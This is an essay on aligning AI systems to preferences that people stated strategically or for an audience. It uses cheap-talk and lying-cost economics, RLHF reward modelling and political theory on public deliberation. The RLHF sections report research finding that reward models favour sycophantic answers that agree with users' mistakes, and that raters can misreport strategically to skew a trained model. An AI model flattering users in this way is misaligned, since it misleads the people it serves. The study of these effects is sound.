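# Aligning AI to preferences that people stated strategically or for an audience

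## How statements made for an audience become training data

AI systems learn what people value largely from what people have said. Developers train them on speeches, reviews, survey answers and ratings, and this training shapes which answers the systems treat as helpful, fair or acceptable. Many of the people who produced this material had motives other than telling the truth, such as winning votes, protecting a reputation or pleasing a reader. Economists and political scientists have studied such statements for decades. AI developers encounter them when they choose a model's alignment target, meaning the preferences, values or standards they train the model to serve.

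Suppose a candidate for parliament privately puts her support for a rent cap at 5, on a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly for), but tells a friendly audience it is 8. Once elected, she votes like someone at 6, backing the bill but also an amendment that weakens it. Which number should an AI system learn from her?

There is a case for treating each number as her preference. The 8 is what she told voters, and they can hold her to it. The 5 is what she would say if she had nobody to please. The 6 reflects what she did when her choice had consequences, though her party was watching.

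### Words, conduct and who is watching

A stated preference is what a person says they want or value, and a revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. A separate distinction is between a public preference, which a person expresses where others can see it, and a private preference, which they would express if no one could reward or punish them for it.

A preference can be stated or revealed, and either kind can be public or private. The candidate's 8 is stated and public. If she writes 5 on an anonymous questionnaire, that preference is stated but private. Her 6 is revealed by a recorded vote, which is highly public, so her conduct doesn't necessarily show what she privately thinks. When social pressure causes the gap between the 5 and the 8, the economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification.

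Pressure only partly explains the 8, because she could arrive at it in several ways. It may be a strategic statement, chosen for its effect on what her listeners do, in this case to get them to turn out and vote. Economists call such a statement "cheap talk" when making it requires no sacrifice and nobody can check it. It may be a performative statement, chosen for how it makes her look. She would then say 8 even to people without a vote, as long as she wanted their good opinion. Or she may have talked herself into it, so that after forty rallies she believes the 8 while she says it and would give the same answer on an anonymous questionnaire that evening. This puts some strain on the definition of a private preference, since removing the audience for one evening no longer brings back the 5. The rewards would have to have been absent all along. Finally, she may be wrong about the bill, and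 would drop to 5 if somebody explained what was in it.

These causes need different remedies. Anonymity helps against performance, but it does little against strategy if the speaker still expects her answer to affect the outcome, which is why people vote tactically even when the ballot is secret. Explaining the bill helps only against error. Honest mistakes often go in either direction, while strategy, performance and self-deception tend to shift statements towards whatever the audience rewards.

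### The routes into a model

The largest route into training data is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed pretraining text from 30 sources. These include Hansard, the official record of the British parliament, with Commons debates from 1918 onwards. The team filtered the collection for foreign-language text, scanning errors, toxic passages and personal data, and removed near-duplicates, but filters of this kind cannot separate sincere speeches from calculated ones.

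A pretrained model can correctly predict both an 8 at a rally and a 5 in a diary, so pretraining alone does not require anyone to treat the 8 as the right answer. The problem starts when a developer uses such text as a standard for how the model should answer.

Fine-tuning, a second and smaller round of training on selected material, can teach a model to give public statements as its own opinions. In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) trained separate versions of Llama Chat, an open chatbot, on the speeches of five party groups, drawn from a corpus of 87,221 European Parliament speeches. They presented each speech as the reply to a question of the form "What is your opinion on" followed by the title of the debate, so the model learned to answer questions about its opinions with what members had said in parliament. They then tested the models on 22 policy statements from a voter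 questionnaire and found that the trained versions had moved substantially towards their parties' positions, more reliably for the Greens or the far right than for broad centrist groups. But they compared the models' answers with the parties' official answers to the questionnaire, which are also public preferences, so a model could score perfectly without carrying any information about what any member privately wanted.

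The more recent *ParliaBench* (2025) has the same feature. It evaluates 27,560 generated parliamentary speeches, and fine-tuned models beat untuned ones on measures of political authenticity, meaning how closely a speech resembles the way a party talks. That is the right goal for a speech generator, but the same data would be a riskier guide for a system meant to advise on what legislators or their voters want. A company that fine-tunes a shopping assistant on customer reviews takes a similar risk.

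Written principles are a third route. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the content of such a document directly shapes how its model Claude behaves. Anthropic wrote that one itself, but developers have also asked the public. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, who contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers truthfully told participants that the process would produce rules for training an AI chatbot, which also gave every participant a reason to think about what their vote would do.

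The scoring rule could give voters a reason to misstate their views. Huang and colleagues sorted voters into two opinion groups and multiplied the estimated chance of agreement in one group by that in the other. Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If 90 per cent of both groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.81 and gets in. If enough members of one group vote against a statement they mildly like to lower that group's agreement to 75 per cent, the score drops to 0.68 and the statement is left out. The fact that the design allows this is not evidence that anyone did it.

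OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, the written rules for its models, and then adopted changes where the two disagreed. In related work, OpenAI asked participants to rate criteria for a good response from -10 to 10, where the size of the number showed how much they cared. Anyone who suspects that larger numbers count for more has a motive to write 10 when they mean 6.

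### How ratings become a reward

The last route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

The standard bridge from marks to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

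$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A reward gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so for a single pair, if a share p of raters chose A, the fitted gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as a binary logit model, a standard tool in economics for inferring what people want from the options they choose.

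That inference assumes that raters mark what they prefer, with some noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reading, which treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting marks as noisy observations of one common truth. The formula has no term for what a rater hopes to bring about, or for who will see the mark. Suppose raters compare a warm endorsement of the rent cap with a balanced account of it, and privately split 50 to 50, so the true gap is zero. If 70 per cent mark the endorsement because it seems the respectable choice, the fitted gap is 0.85, and the reward model will continue to give higher scores to endorsements.

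Raters have an audience because they are usually paid workers in managed operations, and their ratings go to an employer or contractor. They can also have strategic reasons to misreport their preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an option for every rival it beats. A well-known weakness of this rule is that voters can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, meaning that a participant can gain by misreporting their preferences. In their analysis, a single strategic rater among several can leave the trained model substantially misaligned. This result does not show how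 often real raters misreport strategically.

### Why more data does not help

A natural hope is that large numbers will wash all this out. They wash out part of it. Imagine many candidates who all privately sit at 5, and let each statement be the private preference plus a shared bias b plus a random error with a standard deviation of s. The average of n independent statements then has an expected squared error of

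$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. The values below are the typical (root-mean-square) error when the random error is 2 points and the shared bias is either zero or the candidate's 3 points.

| Statements averaged | No shared bias | Shared bias of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.61 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 3.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 3.00 |

In the right-hand column, the average settles on 8. The margin of error calculated from the statements keeps shrinking, so confidence in that figure grows. Checking how closely the statements agree would not expose the problem either, because a bias that everyone shares does not change the spread of the statements.

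Bias in only some of the ratings can still shift the fitted reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through such a case with illustrative numbers in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They write about distress among raters, but the same arithmetic applies to raters who want to look good. If a fifth of the ratings come from people who are 15 percentage points more likely to mark A than they would otherwise be, the overall share for A rises from 50 to 53 per cent, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to about 0.12.

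A reward shift of 0.12 is harmless for one pair of responses, but the next stage of training can enlarge its effect. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the idealised case, the shift multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.12/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The odds rise by 13 per cent when β is 1 and more than triple when it is 0.1.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish a bias that raters share from correlation between their judgements. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 and their judgements correlate at 0.1 within a cluster, those judgements provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation makes any bias harder to measure but doesn't change its average size. Even independent raters would pass on a bias if they all shared it.

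Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, reached the same conclusion about the bias towards answers that agree with the user. They showed that, even with unlimited data and a reward model free to fit it, a sufficiently strong bias in the raters' comparisons ends up in the reward. They then tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, responses that went along with the mistake scored higher on average than responses that corrected it. The test measured reward models and not raters, so it cannot prove where the bias came from. One explanation they suggest is that a rater may prefer the supportive, face-saving answer without sharing the user's belief, which is close to performance as defined above.

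Preference labels record which response won but not why, so a bias in them can also spread beyond the cases that produced it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if most of the winning responses in a dataset are polite, a Bradley-Terry reward model may raise the value of politeness everywhere, including where it is irrelevant.

### Four views of the candidate's number

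Someone who has only the 8 cannot tell whether it is sincere or a 5 with 3 points added, however many similar statements they collect. Choosing a target therefore requires something besides the statements, and there are four main views of what that should be. The first is to accept the 8, because she said it in public and others relied on it. The second is to estimate her sincere rating, the 5. The third is to go by her behaviour instead of her words, which gives a 6. The fourth is to ask her again under conditions where she gains nothing by saying 8.

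Some of the disagreement is moral, above all over whether a person's public word has its own authority, but much of the rest depends on facts. Inferring private views from public statements is promising if the two differ by a regular amount, but close to guesswork if the amount varies from speaker to speaker. Accepting the politician's stated 8 is more attractive if politicians mostly keep their promises, because the 8 then predicts her actions better than her private doubts would. The case for using behaviour depends on whether votes and purchases are less staged than talk, and the case for new incentives depends on whether a procedure can remove the gain from misreporting without losing much of the information. All four approaches also depend on whether a model trained on a thousand speeches like hers learns the number 8 or the habit of saying 8 to people who want to hear it.

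## What can be inferred from a statement meant to influence its listener

A listener who knows why the candidate said 8 can learn more from it than one who knows only the number. How much more depends mainly on what the candidate wants her listeners to do and what penalty she faces for exaggerating. Economists have worked out the answer for simple cases, beginning with cheap talk, where exaggerating carries no penalty.

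### When talk costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. In its most common version, a speaker knows a value t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. She sends a message, and the listener picks an action y. The listener wants y to match t and loses (y − t)². The speaker wants y to be higher than t by a fixed amount b, so she loses (y − t − b)². Both know b, but the listener cannot check the message.

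Exact reports are not stable here. Suppose b is 0.05. If the listener believed every number, a speaker at 0.40 would say 0.45 and get exactly the action she wanted. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.05, and the speaker would then do better to say 0.50. This never settles, because the speaker can always exaggerate a little more without penalty.

Vague reports can survive. Imagine that the speaker says only "low" or "high", and the listener responds with the middle of the range that each word covers. A speaker just below the cutoff would like a slightly higher action than "low" gets her, but the only other action available is a lot higher, and she dislikes overshooting as much as undershooting. The cutoff has to fall where she is indifferent between the two words. If the category below it has width w₁ and the one above has width w₂, the listener's two actions lie w₁/2 below the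 cutoff and w₂/2 above it. Her ideal action lies b above it, so she is indifferent when

$$\frac{w_1}{2} + b = \frac{w_2}{2} - b, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w_2 = w_1 + 4b$$

Each category is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. Wolitzky (2024) proves in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that every equilibrium of the model divides the values into intervals like these. In an equilibrium, neither the speaker nor the listener would gain by changing only their own strategy.

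With b = 1/20, each category must be 0.2 wider than the last. Four categories would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, but the whole range is only 1 wide. Three categories fit, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the cuts fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. The listener's expected squared error is one twelfth of the sum of the cubed widths, or about 0.016. If the speaker said nothing, the listener would choose 0.5 and the expected squared error would be one twelfth, or about 0.083.

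The next table shows how quickly the detail disappears as interests diverge. The rows for 0.01 and 0.12 use values from *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which turned the model into a test for chatbots.

| Speaker's bias b | Most categories possible | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

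If b is 1/4 or more, a second category would have to be wider than the first by at least the whole range. That is impossible, so the speaker can convey nothing.

If the candidate's words were pure cheap talk, a listener would learn very little from her 8. Suppose she wants voters to place her 1.5 points higher than she is on the scale from 0 to 10, which makes b equal to 0.15. She can then convey only whether her position is above or below 2. If her private position is 5, she falls in the upper category, and the listener guesses 6.

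The speaker loses from this too. With b = 1/20, her expected loss is about 0.018, but it would be only 0.0025 if she could commit to telling the truth. Crawford and Sobel showed that before she learns the value, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most categories, but nothing guarantees that they will reach it. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium too, in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to make any of them informative.

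A speaker with a small bias has no reason to exaggerate when the possible true values are far enough apart. In Wolitzky's example, the value can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. To exaggerate, the speaker would have to overstate it by at least 1/4, and if her bias b is below 1/8, that would leave the result further from her ideal than telling the truth would. Many factual questions have answers separated in this way, though opinions on a rent cap are not.

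Models of cheap talk explain why speakers are vague better than they explain why speakers exaggerate. The labels for the categories are arbitrary, so the upper one could be called "8", "3" or "warmly in favour". A listener who knows which category each label stands for makes no error on average. To explain why speakers keep overstating in ordinary language, economists had to give words a literal meaning and add a penalty for departing from it.

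### When exaggeration has a price

Misleading people has some downside for most speakers. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists penalties for being caught, the effort of faking evidence and a dislike of lying itself. In his model, lying makes the speaker worse off by an amount that grows at an increasing rate as the message moves away from the truth.

The simplest case to solve is one where the values can lie anywhere on the number line. The speaker at t chooses a message m to minimise

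$$(y - t - b)^2 + k(m - t)^2$$

where k measures how much she minds departing from the truth. The quantity y can be an action, such as a vote, or just what the audience comes to think of her, so the formula covers performative as well as strategic statements.

To find the equilibrium, start from the guess that every speaker adds the same amount d. The listener then subtracts d, so y = m − d. Putting this into the formula and setting its derivative with respect to m to zero gives

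$$(m - d - t - b) + k(m - t) = 0$$

The guess also requires m = t + d, which reduces the equation to −b + kd = 0. So d = b/k, and the equilibrium message is

$$m = t + \frac{b}{k}$$

This is a special case of an equation in Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*. Speakers exaggerate more when they have more to gain from a higher y, and less when they have more to lose by lying.

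With b = 1.5 and k = 0.5, the candidate adds 3 points, so if her private score is 5, she says 8. A listener who knows b and k subtracts 3 and recovers the 5. A literal learner, which takes statements at face value, records 8. If every candidate has the same b and k, every stated score rises by 3 points and informed listeners discount for it, which economists call language inflation.

Adding 3 points gains her nothing, since an informed listener still concludes that her real number is 5. But listeners expect candidates to add 3 points, so if she alone says 5, they will conclude that her real number is 2. The table shows what she loses from each choice.

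| She says | Listener concludes | Loss from the listener's view of her | Lying cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 20.25 | 0 | 20.25 |
| 7 | 4 | 6.25 | 2 | 8.25 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.25 | 8 | 8.25 |

If all candidates became honest at once and listeners knew it, the candidate's total loss would fall to 2.25, but no candidate can bring that about on her own. Correcting training data with a flat discount runs into the same problem. Subtracting 3 points from every speech recovers the views of speakers who inflate, but it turns the occasional honest 5 into a 2. A learner that takes every speech literally gets only the honest speaker right.

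A flat discount also fails near the ends of a scale. On a scale that stops at 10, a candidate at 7 already has to say 10, so one at 9 cannot claim anything higher. Kartik shows that some speakers near the top will bunch together on the highest messages however much they dislike lying, so even a perfectly informed listener cannot tell them apart. Near the bottom, a flat discount subtracts too much. Kartik and colleagues solve a case with a floor at 0 and no ceiling, in which a speaker at the floor tells the truth and exaggeration rises towards b/k further up. With the candidate's b and k, someone at 5 adds about 2.8 points but someone at 1 adds only about 1.8, so subtracting 3 from her statement would put her below zero.

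### Listeners who believe every word

So far the listener has known about the exaggeration. Many real audiences include people who don't, and Kartik and colleagues show that their presence can produce inflation even if lying costs nothing. Let a share α of the audience take the message literally while the rest decode it correctly, and let the speaker care about the average reaction. The literal listeners act on m and the others on t, so she gets the average she wants when

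$$(1 - \alpha)t + \alpha m = t + b, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad m = t + \frac{b}{\alpha}$$

If half the candidate's audience is literal-minded, she again adds 3 points and says 8. Half her listeners believe the 8, the others work out that the true number is 5, and the average belief is 6.5, which is exactly what she wanted. Exaggerating now helps her and harms the listeners who believed her. She also said 8 when everyone saw through her and she incurred a penalty for lying, so a reader can't tell from a transcript which situation produced the statement.

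Warning credulous listeners can make matters worse. If the share of listeners who take the speaker literally falls from a half to a quarter, she doubles her exaggeration to 6 points to get the same average. On a scale with a maximum, more speakers then bunch at the highest messages. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, conclude that educating naive listeners may reduce the information that everyone receives. Reducing the speaker's bias avoids this side effect because she then exaggerates less.

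Kartik and colleagues point out that it is enough for the speaker to believe that a listener might be naive, even if none is.

A literal learner is a naive listener in this sense, though none of these economists had AI systems in mind. The right discount depends on who the speaker thinks is listening. If the candidate knew that her whole audience was made up of literal learners, α would be 1 and she would say 6.5. A developer who still subtracted 3 points would then record 3.5, which is as far below her private 5 as the uncorrected 6.5 is above it.

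### Several audiences at once

Politicians often want different things from the different groups they speak to. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, added a second listener to the cheap-talk model. A speaker who can message each listener separately tells each one as much as she would if the other did not exist. When both hear the same message and matter equally to her, she behaves as if she faced a single listener whose conflict with her is the average of her conflicts with the two.

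The averaging can make her honest. Suppose the candidate wants tenants to think she is 1.5 points keener on the rent cap than she is, and wants landlords to think she is 1.5 points less keen. She has reason to exaggerate her support at a closed meeting of tenants and to play it down at a landlords' dinner. On television, where both groups hear her, the two motives cancel if she gives the groups equal weight, and her best choice is to give her true number. If tenants carry three quarters of the weight, the average bias is 0.75. With the earlier lying cost of k = 0.5, she then adds 1.5 points instead of 3 and says 6.5.

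Speaking publicly can also make a statement uninformative. If the candidate has no conflict with her campaign manager but would like to mislead a rival party by 6 points, the average conflict is 3 points on a 10-point scale, or b = 0.3. That is above the limit of 1/4, so if her words affect her only through how the listeners respond, a statement that both can hear conveys nothing, although she would have told the manager everything in private.

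A remark to a selected group is therefore not automatically closer to a private preference than a speech to the whole country. A speech in parliament may reach the member's own party, the opposition, local voters and the press, and their relative importance changes from one debate to the next. If the same member states an 8 on two occasions, each may need a different discount, and a transcript seldom records whom she was trying to impress.

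### "6 is the new 5"

*Communication in context*, an experiment by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, shows that the meaning of a number changes with the speaker's situation. One participant, the sender, told another, the receiver, how many dollars from 0 to 10 she would give him if he agreed to play. If he declined, both got $2. If he accepted, she got control of $10 and could divide it however she liked, regardless of her offer. In the competitive version, two senders made offers, the receiver picked one or neither, and a rejected sender got $2.

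The researchers ran the experiment with 189 New York University students, who played eight rounds without learning the results, and 994 online workers, who played once for smaller sums. Competition raised the average offer from $4.90 to $5.90 across all laboratory rounds, and from $4.75 to $5.15 online (converted to the same scale). Senders actually handed over only slightly more, and the difference was not statistically significant. Receivers did not expect significantly more money either, so they had evidently discounted the higher offers.

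Competition most clearly changed the meaning of a $6 offer. Without competition, the offer was rare and looked like a warning sign, since more than half of the senders who made it then gave nothing. With competition, it was common in the laboratory, and fewer than a fifth of the senders who made it gave nothing. Casella and colleagues write that "6 is the new 5" because laboratory receivers expected nearly the same after a $6 offer with competition as after a $5 offer without it.

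The evidence has some weaknesses. Only 32 offers of $6 were made without competition in all the laboratory rounds, and only 8 online. Online participants also read offers more literally, and most often expected $6 after a competitive offer of $6. The experiment compared promises with payments, so applying it to political opinions is an extrapolation. Still, a model trained to take the laboratory offers literally would infer that competition had made people a dollar more generous, when their generosity had hardly changed.

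Casella and colleagues explain the result by an aversion to lying. People who dislike breaking their word care about the words themselves, which ties the offer to its literal meaning. If they only disliked disappointing others, they would care about what the receiver expects, and any words that created the right expectation would do. In the paper's simple model, some senders always keep their word and the rest always give nothing. Competition then makes it possible for honest senders to use more than one offer. But payments were more scattered, and offers of $7 more common, than the model implies.

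### When speakers exaggerate by different amounts

The informed listener had to know b/k to subtract it. Casella and colleagues note that if people differ in both generosity and lying costs, a high offer may come from a generous person or from one who lies easily. The candidate's 8 is ambiguous in the same way. With b = 1.5, it fits a private 2 if k is 0.25, a private 5 if k is 0.5 and a private 7 if k is 1.5.

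A statement meant to influence its listener can still carry some information about the speaker's private view. Suppose a group of candidates has private ratings that average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and they exaggerate by an average of 3 points, also with a standard deviation of 2. Assume that the two are unrelated and follow bell curves. One candidate says 10, which is 2 points above the group's average statement of 8. Subtracting 3 gives 7, but the best estimate is 6, because on average half of those 2 points come from unusual exaggeration and half from unusual support. Using the statement reduces the typical error for an individual from 2 points to about 1.4, and even a sophisticated listener can't reduce it further without more information.

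A group's average preference is much easier to infer than any one person's. If a developer knows that people exaggerate by 3 points on average, and a large sample of statements averages 8, then the private preferences average 5, though each person's remains uncertain. This helps much more when a system is meant to reflect what a population wants than when it has to serve one person. The developer has to estimate the average exaggeration from evidence other than the statements.

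These calculations assume that speakers' habits stay the same. But people who notice that listeners react less to their words have less reason to exaggerate. This is part of Frankel and Kartik's argument for giving less weight to data that people can manipulate.

A statement that goes against the speaker's interest is easier to interpret. Ottaviani and Squintani describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the listener doesn't know whether the speaker is unbiased or biased upwards. In that model the listener can learn low values exactly, because a speaker who wants to seem keener gains nothing by reporting a low value. If a candidate tells a hall full of tenants that she is at 3 on the rent cap, the listener has little reason to discount it.

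A listener can also learn which of two things a speaker rates higher, even when the ratings themselves are unreliable. Wolitzky presents an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, earns the same from either, and knows which one would suit the buyer better. Praise for both would be uninformative, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Hearing the comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, if the candidate adds 3 points to her rating of every policy, her 8 for the rent cap and 6 for a new stadium still show that she prefers the rent cap by 2 points.

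That is encouraging for RLHF, which learns from comparisons, but it holds only if the speaker has the same incentive to inflate both options. Raters who favour whichever response looks respectable inflate only that response, which biases the comparison.

### More truth than the theory predicts

Laboratory tests of the cheap-talk game support its main prediction, that speakers convey less information as their interests diverge from the listener's. However, speakers frequently convey more than even the most informative equilibrium allows, according to a summary of this work by Hasani Balyani and colleagues. Cai and Wang reported both patterns in 2006.

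Lying costs could explain this excess, as Kartik suggests, and so could naive listeners. Ottaviani and Squintani find that the experiments broadly match their model, because the subjects inflate their language and the highest messages are less informative than low ones. The candidate's 8 is therefore probably more informative than the cheap-talk calculation implied. But the experimenters set the conflict of interest and told the subjects what it was, while a developer reading old speeches isn't told what the speaker's conflict of interest was.

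Language models in the speaker's role are even more informative. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models a value, a bias and the payoff rule, and asked each for a single message. They measured the information in the messages on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full disclosure). With a bias of 0.12, the models averaged about 0.82, excluding one that often broke the required format, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. The models typically stated the true value plus their bias rather than a vague category, so a listener who had learned the pattern could recover the true value exactly. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

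Exactly b is the right amount to add when every listener takes statements literally. The listener in this test was a statistical procedure that had already learned how each model spoke, so the models did better with open exaggeration than they would have with the vague strategy. The models were also only speakers in this test, so it gives no evidence that a model trained on inflated human statements learns to discount them.

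A speaker that learns by trial and error may never settle on a fixed amount of inflation. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) had a simple reinforcement-learning program send messages to a listener who always knew its current strategy. They proved that no stable outcome exists when the two sides' interests differ. In their simulations, the program used a single message for all values above a threshold. Below the threshold, it revealed almost everything but kept inflating its messages, so their meaning kept changing. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium of the original model. This result depends on the listener keeping up with the speaker's changing strategy, and a discount for inflation that is estimated only once would go out of date.

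### Speakers who do not know that a model will learn from them

In all these models, the speaker chooses her words for the listener who interprets them. This fits the volunteers who voted on rules for Anthropic's chatbot, because the researchers had told them what the votes were for. It doesn't fit a member of parliament in 1950, who chose her words for her colleagues and voters rather than for a language model later trained on the record.

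A developer who overhears speeches through an archive can discount them without provoking the speakers into exaggerating more, because the speeches are already fixed. If the original audience could have recovered the speaker's 5 by subtracting 3, the developer can do the same. The relevant values of b and k are those that applied between the speaker and that audience, including anyone she believed might take her literally.

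When a politician spoke in a debate, her contemporaries knew things that the transcript leaves out. They may have known that an election was close, or that she was hoping for a job in government. Historians can reconstruct some of this for a well-documented debate, but a developer using an anonymous product review may not know whether the writer wanted to help other buyers, punish the seller or collect a discount.

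The advantage of a fixed archive disappears once people learn that developers train models on what they write. The model then becomes another audience that speakers take into account. A campaigner who hopes to influence its answers may exaggerate more, while someone who wants it to serve her well has a reason to be accurate. Developers would need to discount statements made before and after that change by different amounts, even if the same person used the same words.

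The formulas also assume that the speaker knows t. A candidate who has convinced herself that her answer is 8 incurs no penalty for lying when she says it, because she believes it. Subtracting 3 points would then give 5, which she no longer believes.

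## The case for accepting public statements as the target

Subtracting 3 points from the candidate's 8 makes sense if the goal is to find out what she privately wants. People who would accept the 8 have a different goal. Some think collective decisions should rest on what people are willing to say in public. Others think she committed herself to the 8 by saying it.

### Hypocrisy that helps

The political theorist Jon Elster, in *The Market and the Forum* (1986), contrasts shopping with politics. Shoppers mostly choose between things that affect only themselves, so nobody else has grounds to object to their tastes. A decision on a rent cap affects other people, who can fairly ask for reasons, and nobody can offer "because it's good for me" as a reason in a public debate. Elster also assumes, following Pascal, that someone who keeps praising the common good "will end up having the preferences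 that initially one was faking".

The candidate who believes her 8 after forty rallies might be an example. But if she changed only to relieve the strain of saying one thing and thinking another, Elster would not count the new preference as fully her own. He would do so only if the reasons she gave had persuaded her.

In a 1995 essay, translated into French as *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), Elster makes an argument that doesn't depend on speakers having a change of heart. He assumes that they are rational and entirely self-interested, and asks why they would use impartial arguments. Such arguments can win over people who have no stake in the matter, and open selfishness may bring social penalties. But the argument can't fit the speaker's interests too neatly. If rich people call for a tax cut for all of the rich and nobody else, few listeners will believe that it benefits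 everyone. They would do better to propose a cut for some of the rich and some poorer people. The need to look impartial then changes the proposal as well as the wording, an effect Elster calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A speaker who wants public support has to offer reasons other than her own advantage.
2. Listeners distrust an impartial reason that serves the speaker perfectly, so she has to back a proposal that also gives something to others.
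3. Once she has argued for it in public, she finds it hard to back out.
4. Public argument therefore tends to produce fairer decisions than bargaining does, even among insincere speakers.

Using public statements as the alignment target also assumes that an AI system should serve the fairer position rather than the speaker's private wish, an assumption that is not Elster's. For example, a councillor who owns several flats might want no rent cap at all. He can't complain in public about his own income, so he argues that a cap would discourage repairs, and he supports one that exempts landlords who renovate. A system that acted on his private wish instead would discard his concession to tenants.

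Elster claims only that decisions are fairer on average, and he describes his reasoning as speculative. Other things being equal, he even prefers private debate to public debate, because people in public stick to their positions and try to outbid each other. The American Federal Convention of 1787 met in secret, and he rates its debates far above those of the French Constituent Assembly, which met in front of noisy spectators. But secrecy also encourages bargaining. Southern delegates to the American convention hardly tried to defend slavery as moral and instead threatened to leave the Union. Elster suspects that an audience might have forced them to be more careful.

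### Preferences that people keep to themselves

Robert Goodin defends filtering people's preferences more directly. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, a chapter that first appeared in 1986 alongside Elster's, starts from a problem for utilitarianism and other theories that aim to give people what they want. Some preferences are too perverse to deserve any respect, but a theory that looks only at satisfaction can't distinguish feeding a starving man from indulging his sadism. As Elster summarises it, Goodin's solution is to let people filter their own preferences through self-censorship. That gives an argument of this form:

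1. Some preferences have no claim to influence a collective decision.
2. A procedure that counts every preference gives them influence anyway, so it needs a filter.
3. When people keep such preferences to themselves, they do the filtering, and no official has to decide whose wishes count.
4. A collective decision may therefore rest on the preferences that people are willing to express, even if they privately have others.

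Perhaps the candidate is privately at 5 because she looks down on renters, and she would be ashamed to say so. A system that recovers the 5 then lets her contempt influence housing policy. But she might instead have a well-founded worry that the cap will stop new building, and hide it because the crowd would boo. Self-censorship removes whatever the audience won't tolerate, including good reasons, so the argument is only as strong as the audience's judgement. Another question is how much to filter. Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) discusses moral, political, altruistic and antisocial preferences under the heading of laundering.

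### What lobbyists do in public and in private

If publicity makes people more impartial, they should talk more about the common good in public than in private. The political scientist Daniel Naurin tested this on business lobbyists, whom he chose because he assumed that nobody in politics thinks more like a market trader. For *Deliberation behind closed doors* (2007), he put scenarios to lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm and compared their answers with a sample of previously confidential lobbying letters. This let him compare settings with different degrees of openness. His *Public deliberation* (2006) reports that the fieldwork included about 30 face-to-face interviews.

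Naurin found the opposite of what Elster's argument predicts. Industry lobbyists tended to stress their group's selfish interests more in public than in private. In private, successful lobbyists relied on argument more than on threats or deals, even in the most secretive meetings. In *Backstage behaviour?* (2007), Naurin concludes that the results favour negotiation theory, which predicts that people take harder positions in public. He still needs the theory of public deliberation to explain why lobbyists argue at all when nobody is watching.

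The difference may depend on who is in the audience. Elster assumes an audience of citizens who expect public-spirited reasons. Negotiation theorists assume constituents who have already made up their minds and want to see their representative fight for them. In *Taking Transparency Seriously*, Naurin measures how public a speech is by how varied its listeners are. He considers a speech to a thousand like-minded members less public than one to fifty people who include opponents, independent experts and the speaker's parents.

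By that measure, the candidate's 8 was not very public, because she said it to a friendly crowd that wanted her on its side. Elster's argument therefore gives little reason to think the 8 is fairer than the 5. It gives more weight to what she would say on television to tenants and landlords together, which was 5 in the earlier example, where both groups mattered equally to her.

The study is small, and Naurin says it is unclear how far the findings extend to other political actors. It is also about lobbyists, who try to influence decisions that other people make. Applying the results to election speeches is an extrapolation, and applying them to people who rate chatbot responses is a bigger one.

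### When the pressure is cruel or comes from a few

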